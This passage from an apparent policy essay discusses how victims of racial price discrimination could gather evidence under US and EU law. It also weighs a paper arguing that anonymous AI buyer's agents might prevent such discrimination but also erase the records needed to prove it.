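A paired audit by a newspaper or a civil rights group could supply the missing facts. The testers may be unable to sue, because some US courts have held that section 1981 doesn't protect people who never meant to buy. If so, a real customer would have to bring the case and use the audit as evidence.

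Under EU law, once a customer presents facts that suggest discrimination, the seller has to prove that there was none. But the customer needs those facts first, and statistics on what different ethnic groups pay are hard to get. Sellers may not have them either, because EU law strictly limits the collection of data on ethnic origin. *Price discrimination, algorithmic decision-making, and European non-discrimination law* suggests that customers might use their data protection rights to ask how a company set their price.

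### When the buyer is anonymous

*Private Again* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) argues that a buyer's agent could prevent discrimination by hiding who its client is, but that this might also remove evidence of it. In their example, the agent shops through its own account, pays with a single-use card or cryptocurrency, and has the goods sent to a parcel locker. The seller can't connect the purchase to a person or to that person's other purchases, so it has no name, address or history from which to guess the buyer's race. It therefore has to treat all such buyers alike.

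The same secrecy would weaken a lawsuit at every stage. To prove disparate treatment, a buyer has to show that the seller knew or guessed her race and treated a similar customer of another race better. An anonymous sale leaves no record of either. A disparate impact claim requires comparing what different groups paid, but a seller that deals only with anonymous agents has no data on groups. Her suit might even be dismissed at the outset, because she can't demand the seller's records until she describes facts that support her claim, and she doesn't have those facts.

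If the anonymity is complete, losing this evidence matters less, since a seller that can't tell buyers apart can't treat them differently because of race. The danger is partial anonymity. Mukherjee and Chang acknowledge that payment data, a delivery address, traces left by the buyer's device or links between visits might reveal who the buyer is. A seller's agent could respond to those clues while the official record showed only an anonymous customer.

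Even so, some evidence would remain. An auditor could send a seller two agents that are identical except for their delivery addresses and compare the quotes, without needing the seller's customer records. Mukherjee and Chang also suggest that companies providing buyers' agents could keep client records and release them only when a judge orders it. Those records could help show which groups had paid more.

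A car is harder to buy anonymously than a book because the buyer has to give a name to register it and usually to get a loan. An agent could still negotiate a written price before revealing the buyer's name. If the dealer then added $600 in fees, the buyer would have two offers for the same car, one from before the dealer knew her name and one from after. The dealer might have another explanation for the fees, but she would have more evidence for a complaint than most buyers do.

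Mukherjee and Chang expect the first users of such agents to be mostly wealthy people with technical skills. To protect everyone else, they propose that governments provide or subsidise the agents, or require large platforms to offer them free, much as legal aid helps people who can't afford a lawyer.

Under current US law, a shop can probably ban these agents in its terms of service or require customers to prove that they are human. Mukherjee and Chang compare this to the pass laws that once forced free Black Americans to carry identity papers. The comparison is a stretch, because shops have ordinary reasons to identify customers, such as preventing fraud. They make a stronger, narrower point that banning anonymous agents gives a shop back the information it would need to discriminate.
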